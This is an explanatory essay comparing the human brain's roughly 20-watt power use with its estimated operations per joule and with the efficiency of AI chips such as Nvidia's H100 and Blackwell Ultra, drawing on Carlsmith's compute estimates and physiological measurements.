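# The energy efficiency of the human brain compared with AI hardware

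## Watts, joules and where the 20-watt figure comes from

The human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on roughly 20 watts. A single H100, a processor that Nvidia sells for artificial intelligence (AI), needs hundreds of watts, and companies install such chips by the thousand in data centres. Engineers and neuroscientists compare brains with AI chips partly to learn how much the chips could improve and partly to judge AI's electricity use. Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, call brains "by far the most energy efficient computing devices that we know". This claim used to be uncontroversial, but Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, calculates that language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, already use less energy to produce a word than a person does. Both claims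 depend on the 20-watt figure.

### Units

A joule is a unit of energy, about what it takes to lift an apple one metre. A watt is a rate of energy use, one joule per second. The energy a job takes therefore depends on both the power drawn and the time spent. A chip that draws 700 watts and finishes in one second uses 700 joules, while a 20-watt brain that needs a minute for the same job uses 1,200 joules.

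Electricity bills count energy in watt-hours (one watt for one hour, or 3,600 joules) and food labels count it in kilocalories (about 4,184 joules, the "calories" of everyday speech). For a brain that runs at 20 watts for a day:

20 joules per second × 86,400 seconds = 1,728,000 joules = 0.48 kilowatt-hours ≈ 410 kilocalories

A computer's work is usually measured in FLOPs. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on two floating-point numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations done per second. Dividing operations per second by watts gives operations per joule, the standard measure of a chip's efficiency. Estimates of the brain's operations per joule differ by orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

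### Neurons and artificial networks

The brain contains about 86 billion neurons, cells that signal to one another electrically and chemically. Pumps in each neuron's membrane push sodium out and pull potassium in, which keeps the inside of the cell at about −60 millivolts relative to the outside. When incoming signals push the voltage past a threshold, a brief electrical pulse called a spike, or action potential, travels down the neuron's output fibre, the axon. The axon ends in synapses, the junctions with other neurons, where the spike can release a chemical that makes the next cell more or less likely to fire. This release succeeds only 20% of the time, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* (2025). Olin-Ammentorp puts the number of synapses at between 0.1 and 1 quadrillion (10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵). Each spike and each synaptic event lets ions leak across the membrane,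 and the pumps use energy to move them back.

An artificial neural network is a much simplified version of this. Each artificial neuron multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight (the counterpart of a synapse's strength), adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. Nearly all the work consists of repeated multiplication and addition. Engineers call each pair of operations a multiply-add or multiply-accumulate and usually count it as two FLOPs. Accelerators, chips built for neural network arithmetic, do huge numbers of these steps in parallel. During training, a computer sets the weights by repeatedly running the network on data, measuring its errors and adjusting the weights. Inference is running the trained network on new input, which a language model does one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. AI therefore uses energy for training and then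 more energy each time it is used, whereas a brain both learns and works on the same 20 watts.

### How physiologists measure the brain's power

Researchers measure the brain's power use indirectly, through its blood supply. The brain burns glucose with oxygen and stores very little fuel, so over any few minutes the blood has to deliver what the brain burns. The brain's oxygen consumption is its blood flow multiplied by the difference in oxygen content between the arteries going in and the veins coming out.

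The oxygen difference is easy to get from blood samples. Flow is the hard part, and Kety and Schmidt (1948), in *The Nitrous Oxide Method for the Quantitative Determination of Cerebral Blood Flow*, described how to find it in a conscious person. Their subjects breathed 15% nitrous oxide for ten minutes while the experimenters drew blood from an artery in a limb and from the internal jugular vein at the base of the skull. The amount of gas that the brain has absorbed must equal the amount that arrived minus the amount that left (the Fick principle). After ten minutes the brain and the blood leaving it are in equilibrium, so the venous sample also reveals how much gas the tissue holds. For each 100 grams of brain:

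blood flow = 100 × S × V₁₀ ÷ ∫(A − V) dt

A and V are the arterial and venous concentrations of the gas, V₁₀ is the venous concentration at ten minutes, and the integral runs over those ten minutes. S is the gas's solubility in brain relative to blood, which is very close to 1.

In 34 measurements on 14 healthy young men lying at rest, each 100 grams of brain received an average of 54 cubic centimetres of blood and used 3.3 cubic centimetres of oxygen per minute. Kety and Schmidt checked for likely sources of error. They used a dye test in eight patients to measure how much blood from outside the brain contaminated the jugular sample. Contamination averaged 2.6% and reached 6.5% at most, so they thought the method might read several per cent low. Paired samples from the left and right jugular veins, which might drain different parts of the brain, agreed to within the error of the method.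 Oxygen use varied more between people, with a standard deviation of about 12%.

Burning glucose releases about 21 joules for each millilitre of oxygen consumed, so the brain's oxygen use can be converted to watts. *Synapses*, a review of the brain's energy use, gives 49 millilitres of oxygen a minute for an average 1.4-kilogram brain, which works out at 17 watts. Kety and Schmidt's average for oxygen use gives 16 watts for the same brain.

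Later researchers used positron emission tomography (PET), in which a scanner tracks a radioactive tracer through the body. The usual tracer is a modified glucose. Brain cells take it up and start to break it down but cannot finish, so it stays trapped where the brain was using glucose (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025, *The metabolic costs of cognition*). *Quantitative positron emission tomography reveals regional differences in aerobic glycolysis* draws on scans of 13 men that combined this tracer with labelled water to measure blood flow and labelled oxygen to measure oxygen use. Researchers used samples of arterial blood to convert the images into absolute rates. Functional MRI, the other common brain scan, measures changes in blood oxygenation, which show where activity rises but cannot be converted directly into watts.

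Estimates of the brain's power based on glucose use are slightly higher than those based on oxygen use. Fully oxidising a molecule of glucose takes six molecules of oxygen, but *Where Is the Oxygen?* recounts that Kety found a ratio of 5.54, which he attributed to the brain using some glucose without oxidising it. *Metabolic compartmentalization between astroglia and neurons in physiological and pathophysiological conditions* lists 31 micromoles of glucose and 156 of oxygen per 100 grams per minute (the text has picomoles, evidently a misprint). For a 1.4-kilogram brain, the oxygen rate again gives 17 watts, while the glucose rate gives 20 if all the glucose is oxidised. Some of that gap is probably measurement error, since the ratio of these two rates is about 5 and the same paper quotes 5.5.

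### Why published figures run from 12 to 20 watts

Many of the figures in circulation come instead from dividing the body's power by five, since the brain accounts for a fifth of the body's energy use. That fraction is well supported: *Synapses* reports that the whole resting body consumes 250 millilitres of oxygen a minute, of which the brain consumes 49. The difficulty is choosing a value for the body's power.

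Scientific American's *Does Thinking Really Hard Burn More Calories?* takes a resting rate of 1,300 kilocalories a day, or 63 watts, and assigns one-fifth of it to the brain, which gives 12.6 watts. That resting rate is low; an oxygen consumption of 250 millilitres a minute corresponds to about 87 watts, or 1,800 kilocalories a day. Hypertextbook's *Power of a Human Brain*, a web page that collects such estimates, includes one that takes the body at 100 watts and gets 20, and another that takes a 2,400-kilocalorie daily diet and gets 23. The diet-based estimate applies the one-fifth share incorrectly, because that share holds for a body at rest and a day's diet also includes the energy used in walking about. Popular accounts are sometimes internally inconsistent. *The Human Brain Runs On 20 Watts Of Power* (Spalding, 2026) gives the brain 340 kilocalories a day, which is 16 watts.

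Some sources also measure less than the whole brain. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* estimates that the human cerebral cortex, the brain's outer layer, uses 249 kilocalories a day, or 12 watts. Yet *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* gives about 12 watts for the entire brain, and Coggan co-wrote both that paper and the 2026 paper that gives 20. A press release about the work of the Stanford bioengineer Kwabena Boahen gave a still lower figure of 10 watts, as Zimmer (2006) noted in *You're a Dim Bulb*.

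So 20 watts is a round number at the upper end of what the measurements support, and 16 or 17 would be closer to the oxygen data. The difference hardly matters for comparisons with chips. Even using 12 watts instead of 20 changes an estimate of operations per joule by less than a factor of two, and the number of operations the brain performs is far less certain than its power use.

### Mental effort barely changes the figure

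A processor draws much less power when idle, but the brain's power use changes little. *Appraising the brain's energy budget* (Raichle and Gusnard, 2002) describes the brain's metabolic rate as "remarkably constant" across very different mental and physical activity. Jamadar and colleagues, reviewing the scanning studies, conclude that goal-directed thinking uses only 5% more energy than rest, or about one extra watt.

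Energy use varies more in individual regions than across the whole brain. According to *From a Demand-Based to a Supply-Limited Framework of Brain Metabolism*, a region's glucose use can fall to half its waking level in deep sleep and rise by almost 50% under sensory stimulation. During a task, though, some regions use less energy as others use more, so the total stays nearly steady. Neurons also keep signalling when a person is at rest. In grey matter, the tissue that holds the cell bodies and most of the synapses, Jamadar and colleagues attribute about 70% of the energy use to signalling between neurons.

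In Time's *Does Thinking Burn Calories?*, a researcher named McNay estimates that eight hours of demanding mental work burns about 100 kilocalories more than eight hours of television. That averages 14.5 watts, which would come close to doubling the brain's consumption if the brain used it all. A 5% increase in the brain's consumption would burn only about 7 kilocalories over the same period. If McNay is right, most of the extra energy must be used outside the brain, perhaps by tense muscles and a faster heartbeat.

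### Brain, body and everything else

The 20-watt figure covers only the brain, which depends on the heart, lungs, liver and gut to supply it. The whole body uses about 100 watts at rest. A person's life also requires energy outside the body, such as for growing and cooking food, heating the home, and running a car or train. This outside energy use is much larger than either figure, and it has no single value because it depends on where the person lives and what the analyst counts.

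The result of an efficiency comparison can depend on what is counted as part of each system. In the discussion under *Brain Efficiency*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, its author imagines an AI system that needs one kilowatt for each copy of a human-like agent. He calls it 100 times less efficient than the brain, which implies a figure of 10 watts for the brain, but only 10 times less efficient than the whole body. A fair comparison uses matching boundaries, so a bare chip should be compared with the brain alone, and a data centre, including its cooling and power supplies, with something more like a body.

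Energy from food and electricity should also be counted separately. A kilowatt-hour of bread holds the same energy as a kilowatt-hour from a socket, but a coal-fired power station burns roughly three units of heat to deliver one unit of electricity, and modern farming and transport burn fuel to deliver food. Spalding's article, for example, compares the brain's daily needs, in bananas, with the 207 tonnes of coal that would run the Frontier supercomputer for a day. That much coal contains nearly three times the energy Frontier draws, so the comparison includes the power station's losses but leaves out the fuel used to grow and ship the bananas.

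### Two versions of the question

"Is the brain more efficient than a chip?" can mean two things. It can ask about energy per operation, where the brain's unit is usually the synaptic operation, the effect of one spike arriving at one synapse, often counted as one multiply-add. Or it can ask about energy per useful result, such as a written paragraph or a correct diagnosis. The two are linked:

energy per result = energy per operation × operations per result

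A system can perform more operations per joule and still use more energy per task. Most of the 170 accelerators in the survey Olin-Ammentorp uses perform fewer operations per joule than even his lower estimate for the brain. But a person speaking 200 words a minute on a 20-watt brain uses 6 joules per word, and the language models in his comparison use less, provided that the operator processes many users' requests together.

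The second term explains the reversal. A language model with ten billion weights, each used once per token, needs about 20 billion multiply-adds for a two-token word. In the 0.3 seconds a speaker takes to say the same word, the brain performs at least 20 trillion synaptic operations on Olin-Ammentorp's assumptions, a thousand times as many. Many of these serve sight, hearing, balance and the regulation of the body rather than the word. He counts them all because a living speaker cannot switch them off. Counting only those used for language would lower the human figure, but no one has a reliable way to measure their share.

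## How many operations per joule the brain performs

Physiologists can measure how much energy the brain uses, but the number of operations it performs per joule depends on what counts as an operation. Engineers can calculate a chip's operations per second because each of its arithmetic units completes a known number of multiplications and additions per clock tick. The brain has neither arithmetic units nor a clock. When a spike reaches a synapse, an observer could count one operation, or one for each ion channel that opens, or one for each molecule that crosses the gap, and there is no physical basis for calling any of these the true count.

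*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) is the fullest attempt to find a usable figure. Carlsmith wrote the report for Open Philanthropy and consulted more than 30 experts. It estimates how much computing power would be enough to do the same tasks as the brain. Carlsmith compares this to asking how many bricks would be enough to build a bridge that does the same job as an old steel one, which a builder can sensibly ask even though it makes little sense to call the steel bridge "equivalent" to some number of bricks.

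Carlsmith similarly asks how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can. One of his examples is reviewing a paper submitted to *Nature*, within a week, about as well as an average referee. The computer's method need not resemble the brain's. He assumes that someone has created the right software, which may be very hard, and that the machine has enough memory and bandwidth to keep its arithmetic units busy. The answer may be well above the minimum, just as the old bridge might show that 100,000 bricks are enough when a better design might need far fewer.

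### Counting spikes at synapses

Carlsmith puts most weight on what he calls the mechanistic method, which starts from the cells. He reasons that an event inside a neuron can affect what a person does only if it changes the signals that the neuron sends to other cells. A program that reproduces those signals can therefore leave out most of the neuron's chemistry. It has to cover the transmission of spikes at synapses, each neuron's "decision" whether to fire, learning, and any other signalling between cells. For synaptic transmission he multiplies three numbers:

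synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × FLOPs per spike

= (10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵) × (0.1 to 1) × (1 to 100)

= 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

The number of synapses is uncertain because they are less than a thousandth of a millimetre across, show up only under an electron microscope and begin to decay soon after death.

The firing rate is harder to estimate. Most recordings from living animals show between 0.01 and 10 spikes per second, but electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. On one estimate, more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex hardly ever fire. The brain's energy supply limits the rate more tightly. Lennie (2003), whose figures Carlsmith favours, calculated how much energy each spike uses and estimated that neurons in the human cortex average only 0.16 spikes per second. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and 13 would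 take more than the whole body does. The count of operations therefore depends partly on the brain's energy use, so the two quantities in "operations per joule" are not independent.

Many earlier authors assumed faster firing. Carlsmith lists nine estimates of this type, ranging from about 10¹² to 10¹⁷ operations per second, and attributes most of the spread to different synapse counts and firing rates. Bostrom (1998), for instance, assumed 100 spikes per second and five bits per spike, and got 10¹⁷. Because all nine use the same multiplication, their rough agreement is weak evidence that the multiplication is right.

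The last input is the number of FLOPs per spike. The simplest answer is one, because a spike either arrives or does not, so a program only has to add the synapse's weight to the receiving cell's voltage, without multiplying. The addition need not be precise. One study that Carlsmith cites found at least 4.7 bits of information in a synapse's strength, and he guesses that 8-bit numbers would be enough, whereas a standard FLOP uses 32 bits. His upper figure of 100 FLOPs allows for more complicated processes. After a spike, ion channels in the receiving cell open and close over some 20 milliseconds, and Sarpeshkar (2010) assigned 40 FLOPs to following that time course. Most of the rest is for mechanisms that nobody has worked out, such as how the brain might use the randomness in transmitter release.

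This budget includes no operations for a synapse waiting for a spike. Some simulations instead update every synapse at every time step, typically 1,000 times a second. That alone raises the number of updates by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

### The work inside a neuron

Synapses outnumber neurons by at least a thousand to one, so the neurons' own work might seem negligible. But a program may have to update each neuron every millisecond, whereas a spike reaches any one synapse only once every one to ten seconds. The difference in frequency roughly cancels the difference in number. Carlsmith scaled several models of a single neuron up to a brain of 10¹¹ neurons:

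| Model of the neuron | FLOPs per neuron | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| The simple function in most artificial networks, which turns negative totals to zero | 1 per 10 milliseconds | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich's spiking model, with two equations | 13 per millisecond | 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, which follows the ion currents across the membrane | 120 per 0.1 millisecond | 10¹⁷ |
| Seven-layer artificial network that imitates a detailed model of one cortical neuron | about 10⁷ per millisecond | 10²¹ |
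| The detailed model itself | perhaps 10¹⁰ per millisecond | 10²⁴ |

The choice of neuron model affects the estimate more than any other input, changing it by eleven orders of magnitude. The FLOPs per spike change it by two, and the synapse count and firing rate by one each.

Carlsmith's range stops at 10¹⁷ because his best guess is that even the Hodgkin–Huxley model is more than is needed. Simpler models predict the spikes of real neurons fairly well under some conditions. Gerstner and Naud (2009) report that one such model predicted 60% of the spikes of a pyramidal cell, the most common type of neuron in the cortex, and 82% of the spikes of an interneuron. In those tests, however, the experimenters injected current directly into the cell body of a neuron in a dish. This bypasses the dendrites, the branching fibres where most synapses sit, which are the main subject of the dispute about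 complexity.

In the older picture, dendrites passively carry input to the cell body. Real dendrites can produce spikes of their own, and inputs that arrive close together on a branch can have more effect than their sum. Carlsmith credits Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and now the head of the AI company Anthropic, with an argument that this adds little work. A dendrite is a tree, so it cannot have more junctions than inputs. Take a neuron with 1,000 inputs, and charge 1 FLOP for each addition and 10 for each nonlinear step:

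one point: 1,000 + 10 = 1,010 FLOPs

ten branches of 100 inputs each: 10 × (100 + 10) + 10 + 10 = 1,120 FLOPs

Even with a nonlinear step at every input, the number of operations rises only about elevenfold. Carlsmith acknowledges a gap in this argument. Both models being compared process every input at every time step, while his synapse estimate counts operations only for spikes. Relative to that estimate, a hundred or a thousand branches that need recalculating every millisecond could raise the total by a factor of a hundred or a thousand.

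Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) provide the main evidence for a much higher figure. They trained artificial networks to predict the output of a detailed simulation of one cortical pyramidal cell. Predicting it accurately took a network with seven layers of 128 channels each, which requires about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for a single cell. The complexity seems to come from one type of ion channel, the NMDA receptor, because a network with one hidden layer of 128 units was enough when they removed that receptor from the simulated cell. If modeling every neuron in the brain took the larger network, the total would be 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.

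Carlsmith gives this result limited weight. It was new and unpublished when he wrote, and a smaller network might do as well, as Beniaguev and colleagues expected. They also aimed to match the cell's voltage and the timing of individual spikes very closely, and the brain's performance may not depend on such precision. Their target was a model of a cell, and nobody knows how closely such models match living cells.

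An estimate of the brain's computation must also cover learning and signalling other than ordinary spikes. In a shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), Carlsmith calls learning a significant source of uncertainty but thinks that various models of it fit within 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, partly because many of the changes involved are slow and need less frequent updates. He also considers chemicals that diffuse through the tissue, direct electrical contacts between cells, and glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, which are about as numerous as its neurons. These may well matter to behaviour, but he thinks they are unlikely to add much to the total, because he judges each to be slower, less precise in its targets, less common or less clearly involved in tasks than ordinary spikes.

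The range could also be too high. Neurons are noisy and often duplicate one another's activity, so a program might model groups of neurons instead of individual ones. Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower numbers more persuasive than those for higher ones, though he notes that it is easier to show that a number is enough than to show that a smaller one is not.

Estimates of the brain's operations per joule rest on a limited understanding of how nervous systems process information. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, yet no simulation behaves like the worm across a wide range of conditions. Computing power does not seem to be the main obstacle. Jonas and Kording (2017) tried standard neuroscientific methods on a simulated 6502, an old microprocessor whose workings they could observe and manipulate at will, and the methods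 did not reveal how the chip organises its processing.

### Scaling up from vision

A different approach, which Carlsmith calls the functional method, avoids these questions about cells. Researchers choose a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, measure how much computation the job takes, and scale up to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1988) used the retina, the layer of neural tissue at the back of the eye. He assumed its job is to detect edges and motion, estimated a computer needs 10⁹ calculations per second for this, and scaled up to 10¹⁴ for the whole brain.

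The retina suits the method because experimenters can control the light that falls on it and record the spikes it sends along the optic nerve. Carlsmith estimates that a brain is a thousand to a million times bigger than a retina, depending on whether he compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Scaling up Moravec's estimate for the retina by these factors gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second for the brain. Moravec left out much of what the retina does, such as anticipating motion, signalling when an expected stimulus fails to appear and adapting to changes in lighting. Artificial networks that predict the retina's output spikes capture more of this. By Carlsmith's very uncertain estimate, they would need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for one retina and 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for a brain. The two estimates for the retina differ by a factor of at least 10,000. The networks may do far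 more arithmetic than the task requires, and they still do not reproduce the whole retina.

Carlsmith also made an estimate based on the visual cortex. EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier, uses 10⁹ FLOPs to sort one picture into one of 1,000 categories. People recognise about ten images per second, so matching their pace takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Scaling this up to the whole brain requires two more numbers: the share of the brain's capacity that does the equivalent of classifying images, and how much more computing the classifier would need to match human vision fully. Carlsmith uses shares from 0.003% to 1% and multipliers from 10 to 1,000, values he calls "very made-up", and gets totals from 10¹³ to about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He considers this only weak evidence that the mechanistic range is not much too low.

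### Estimates from communication

Large computers spend much of their time and energy moving data, and so might a large brain. AI Impacts, in *Brain performance in TEPS*, therefore estimated how many messages the brain sends. AI Impacts is a research project on the future of AI, and TEPS stands for traversed edges per second, the score on a supercomputer test in which the machine explores a huge random network by following its links. For a brain, AI Impacts treats each spike that reaches a synapse as one link crossed:

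(1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses) × (0.1 to 2 spikes per second) = 1.8 × 10¹³ to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS

The best supercomputer on the test's 2014 list scored 2.3 × 10¹³, already inside this range.

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* converts links per second into FLOP/s using data from eight supercomputers. Their median ratio was 1.9 billion links per second for each trillion FLOP/s, or about 530 FLOPs per link. If the brain had the same ratio, it would perform between 9 × 10¹⁵ and 3.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

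AI Impacts says it has not investigated whether brains share this ratio, which is the main weakness of the estimate. The ratio reflects how the builders of those machines divided their budgets between processors and wiring. The estimate also starts from the same product of synapses and firing rate that Carlsmith uses, although AI Impacts presents communication as a relatively independent check on estimates of computation. The conversion then uses 530 FLOPs per spike, whereas Carlsmith uses between 1 and 100. The computer scientist Paul Christiano, another adviser to Open Philanthropy, compared the brain with a different machine, Nvidia's V100 chip, and judged the brain's capacity for communication to be similar to that of a single V100 or lower. The V100 performs up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so Carlsmith takes this to suggest 10¹⁴ or less for the brain, about a hundredth of AI Impacts' lowest figure.

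### Dividing by 20 watts

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, given the right software. He puts the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed at under 10%, partly because of the physical limits on computing. These probabilities are his personal judgments, and he stresses that he is not a neuroscientist and that the field has no consensus. He also suspects that the experts who agreed to talk to him tended to favor low estimates.

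Dividing each estimate by 20 watts gives operations per joule:

| Estimate | FLOP/s | FLOPs per joule |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic method | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | 5 × 10¹¹ to 5 × 10¹⁵ |
| Retina, from Moravec's figure | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹⁰ to 5 × 10¹³ |
| Retina, from trained networks | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ | 5 × 10¹⁴ to 5 × 10¹⁸ |
| Visual cortex | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ | 5 × 10¹¹ to 1.5 × 10¹⁶ |
| Communication, from AI Impacts | 9 × 10¹⁵ to 3.4 × 10¹⁷ | 4.5 × 10¹⁴ to 1.7 × 10¹⁶ |
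| Carlsmith's central figure | 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹³ |

A reasonable central estimate is 5 × 10¹³ (50 trillion) FLOPs per joule, though it could be too high or too low by a factor of 100 even if the mechanistic method is sound. At that value, a computer able to do the brain's work would probably need no more than 50 trillion FLOPs for each joule the brain uses.

Olin-Ammentorp counts synaptic operations and so does not have to choose a neuron model. He uses a mean firing rate of 0.7 spikes per second:

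10¹⁴ synapses × 0.7 ÷ 20 watts = 3.5 × 10¹² synaptic operations per joule

10¹⁵ synapses × 0.7 ÷ 20 watts = 3.5 × 10¹³ synaptic operations per joule

That is his published range of 3.5 to 35 trillion. His text describes multiplying by the number of synapses per neuron, but only the total number of synapses produces these results. Carlsmith's inputs, at one FLOP per spike, give 0.5 to 50 trillion. The two ranges agree, as expected, because both multiply a similar firing rate by the same synapse counts.

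Even this simpler count depends on convention. Counting each synaptic operation as a multiply-add, or two FLOPs, doubles Olin-Ammentorp's range to between 7 and 70 trillion FLOPs per joule. Counting only the spikes that release transmitter, which Quanta Magazine puts at 20%, lowers his original range to between 0.7 and 7 trillion synaptic operations per joule. He calls it "undoubtedly reductive" to equate a synapse's release of transmitter with a multiplication.

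### Which watts to charge

All of these figures divide the brain's operations by its entire power, although much of that power goes on carrying signals and keeping cells alive. Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, separated the energy used for computation from the energy used for communication, including action potentials. An earlier version of their paper, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, puts cortical computation at 0.1 watts and long-distance communication at 3.5 watts. Both figures refer to energy from ATP, the molecule that powers the cell's pumps and other machinery. They add up to much less than the brain's 20 watts because they leave out some of the cortex's work and all other parts of the brain, and because cells lose some of the energy in glucose as heat when they make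 ATP.

Charging only the 0.1 watts has a dramatic effect. Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s becomes 10¹⁶ FLOPs per joule, 200 times the figure at 20 watts, and Olin-Ammentorp's range becomes 0.7 to 7 quadrillion synaptic operations per joule. These ratios are too generous, however, because they divide the operations of the whole brain by the energy of the cortex alone. A cortex-only version is possible with two numbers that Carlsmith cites, Sarpeshkar's count of 2.4 × 10¹⁴ synapses in the cortex and Lennie's rate of 0.16 spikes per second:

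2.4 × 10¹⁴ × 0.16 = 3.8 × 10¹³ synaptic operations per second

÷ 0.1 watts = 3.8 × 10¹⁴ per joule for computation alone

÷ 3.6 watts = 1.1 × 10¹³ per joule for computation and communication

This estimate is rough because it takes its firing rate and energy audit from different papers. It suggests that leaving out the energy used for communication raises the brain's operations per joule by a factor of about 36, and that including it brings the cortex back into Olin-Ammentorp's range.

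Comparisons between the brain and chips should include the energy the brain uses for communication. A synaptic operation cannot happen until a spike has travelled down an axon to the synapse, so the brain could not compute on 0.1 watts alone. A chip's rated power also includes the energy used to move numbers between memory and the arithmetic units, so a comparison that leaves out the brain's communication should count only the energy the chip uses for arithmetic.

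Levy and Calvert calculate that a neuron's computation achieves 10⁸ times fewer bits per joule than the physical maximum. This measure counts bits of information, which do not convert directly into FLOPs.

### An exaflop on 20 watts

Popular accounts often credit the brain with "an exaflop on 20 watts", which is 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs per joule. That is a thousand times Carlsmith's central figure and ten times the top of his mechanistic range. The Frontier supercomputer draws 21 megawatts for 1.685 exaflops, according to *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*. An exaflop brain would therefore be about 600,000 times as efficient as Frontier, while a brain at Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be about 600 times as efficient.

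Published figures of an exaflop (10¹⁸ FLOP/s) for the brain are estimates of the computing power needed to simulate it, not measurements of it. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues (2009) estimated that a real-time simulation of the human brain would take more than 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Henry Markram, who founded the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain, gave 10¹⁸ for a very detailed simulation, and Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) gave the same figure for a network of spiking neurons. Counting 1 FLOP for each of 10¹⁵ synapses a thousand times a second also gives 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, but at Carlsmith's firing rates, no spike would have arrived for at least 99.9% of those updates.

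The claim that the brain performs an exaflop is worded much more confidently than the evidence justifies. The figure is still possible, since AI Impacts' highest estimate is a third of an exaflop and Carlsmith's probabilities allow for more.

### What a simulation costs

The computing power needed to simulate a human brain depends on how much detail the model includes. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a model of neural populations, 10¹⁸ for spiking neurons, 10²² for the cells' electrical behaviour, 10²⁵ for a model that includes their metabolism, and 10⁴³ for the random behaviour of single molecules. The brain uses 20 watts whichever model is chosen, so treating these figures as its output would make its estimated efficiency vary by 28 orders of magnitude.

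Stiefel and Coggan's *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* bases its comparison on a relatively detailed brain simulation. The Blue Brain Project's supercomputer drew 270 kilowatts to simulate 10 million neurons of mouse cortex, and needed more than eight hours to reproduce one second of activity. Stiefel and Coggan multiply this power by 10 to scale up to a whole mouse brain and by another 1,000 for a human one. The result is 2.7 gigawatts, from which they conclude that the brain is 9 × 10⁸ times as efficient as the computer. They then multiply this ratio by 30,000, because the simulation ran that many times slower than real time, and get 2.7 × 10¹³.

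The paper's division is wrong. Dividing 2.7 gigawatts by its value of 12 watts for the brain gives 2.25 × 10⁸, a quarter of the printed figure. The correction for speed is sound in principle, since a fair comparison needs the energy for the same second of activity. Eight hours at 2.7 gigawatts takes 7.8 × 10¹³ joules, while the brain uses 12 joules in one second, so the final ratio should be about 6.5 × 10¹².

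The larger problem is that the ratio depends on the computer and the program as well as the brain. The Blue Brain machine performed about 5 billion FLOPs per joule and Frontier performs about 80 billion, so running the same program on hardware like Frontier's might cut the ratio by a factor of 15. Much of the rest of the ratio comes from the detail in the program. Assuming the machine ran at its full rated speed, the scaled-up simulation would need 4 × 10²³ FLOPs for one second of human brain activity. Crediting the brain with all of them gives 2 × 10²² FLOPs per joule, 400 million times Carlsmith's central figure.

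Stiefel and Coggan agree that a machine need not copy biology to match it, but hold that "the same amount of computation has to be carried out" whatever the design. They allow a saving of only a factor of 1,000 for leaving out biological detail, and regard 9 × 10⁸ as a lower bound because the simulation omitted many of the cell's processes. But they assume, without showing it, that the brain's abilities depend on the processes being simulated. A simulation has to calculate the opening of ion channels because its purpose is to reproduce them, but Carlsmith's experts disagree about whether a person's ability to write a paragraph depends on all that detail.

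As Carlsmith points out, predicting a hurricane's behaviour may take a supercomputer, but that does not mean the hurricane could do a supercomputer's work. The test also gives an absurd result when a brain imitates a chip. A V100 draws about 300 watts at full load. A person working through one second of its arithmetic by hand, at one operation per second, would take 10¹⁴ seconds, or about three million years, and their 20-watt brain would use 2 × 10¹⁵ joules in that time. By this standard the chip is nearly 7 × 10¹² times as efficient as the brain, almost exactly the brain's advantage in the corrected Blue Brain figures. Both results show how much energy it takes for one kind of machine to imitate the low-level workings of another.

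In *Energetics of the brain and AI*, Sandberg (2016) distinguishes the energy needed to emulate a brain from the energy needed to run an AI designed from scratch. He expects little correlation between the two, because an AI's energy use might depend only on processing higher-level representations instead of billions of neural firings. He allows that they could be correlated if the human way of thinking turns out to be the best or easiest way to build intelligence in software.

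## How many operations per joule AI chips perform

Manufacturers publish both numbers needed to calculate a chip's operations per joule, its peak speed and its rated power. Nvidia rates the Blackwell Ultra, a chip it introduced in 2025, at 15 petaFLOPS (15 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s) in 4-bit arithmetic and at up to 1,400 watts:

15 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s ÷ 1,400 watts = 1.07 × 10¹³ FLOPs per joule

That is almost 11 trillion FLOPs per joule, about a fifth of Carlsmith's central figure of 50 trillion for the brain. This is a best case, because it assumes that the chip uses its least precise arithmetic and keeps every arithmetic unit busy, and it excludes the power used by the equipment around the chip. In 8-bit arithmetic, the same chip performs 5 petaFLOPS, or 3.6 trillion FLOPs per joule. The older H100, released in 2022, performs 2 petaFLOPS in 8-bit arithmetic at 700 watts, or 2.8 trillion FLOPs per joule.

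Nvidia advertises the Blackwell Ultra as 7.5 times as fast as the H100, but very little of that comes from better efficiency at the same arithmetic. The comparison sets 4-bit operations on the new chip against 8-bit operations on the old one, and the new chip draws twice the power:

2 (power) × 1.25 (8-bit operations per joule) × 3 (moving from 8 bits to 4) = 7.5

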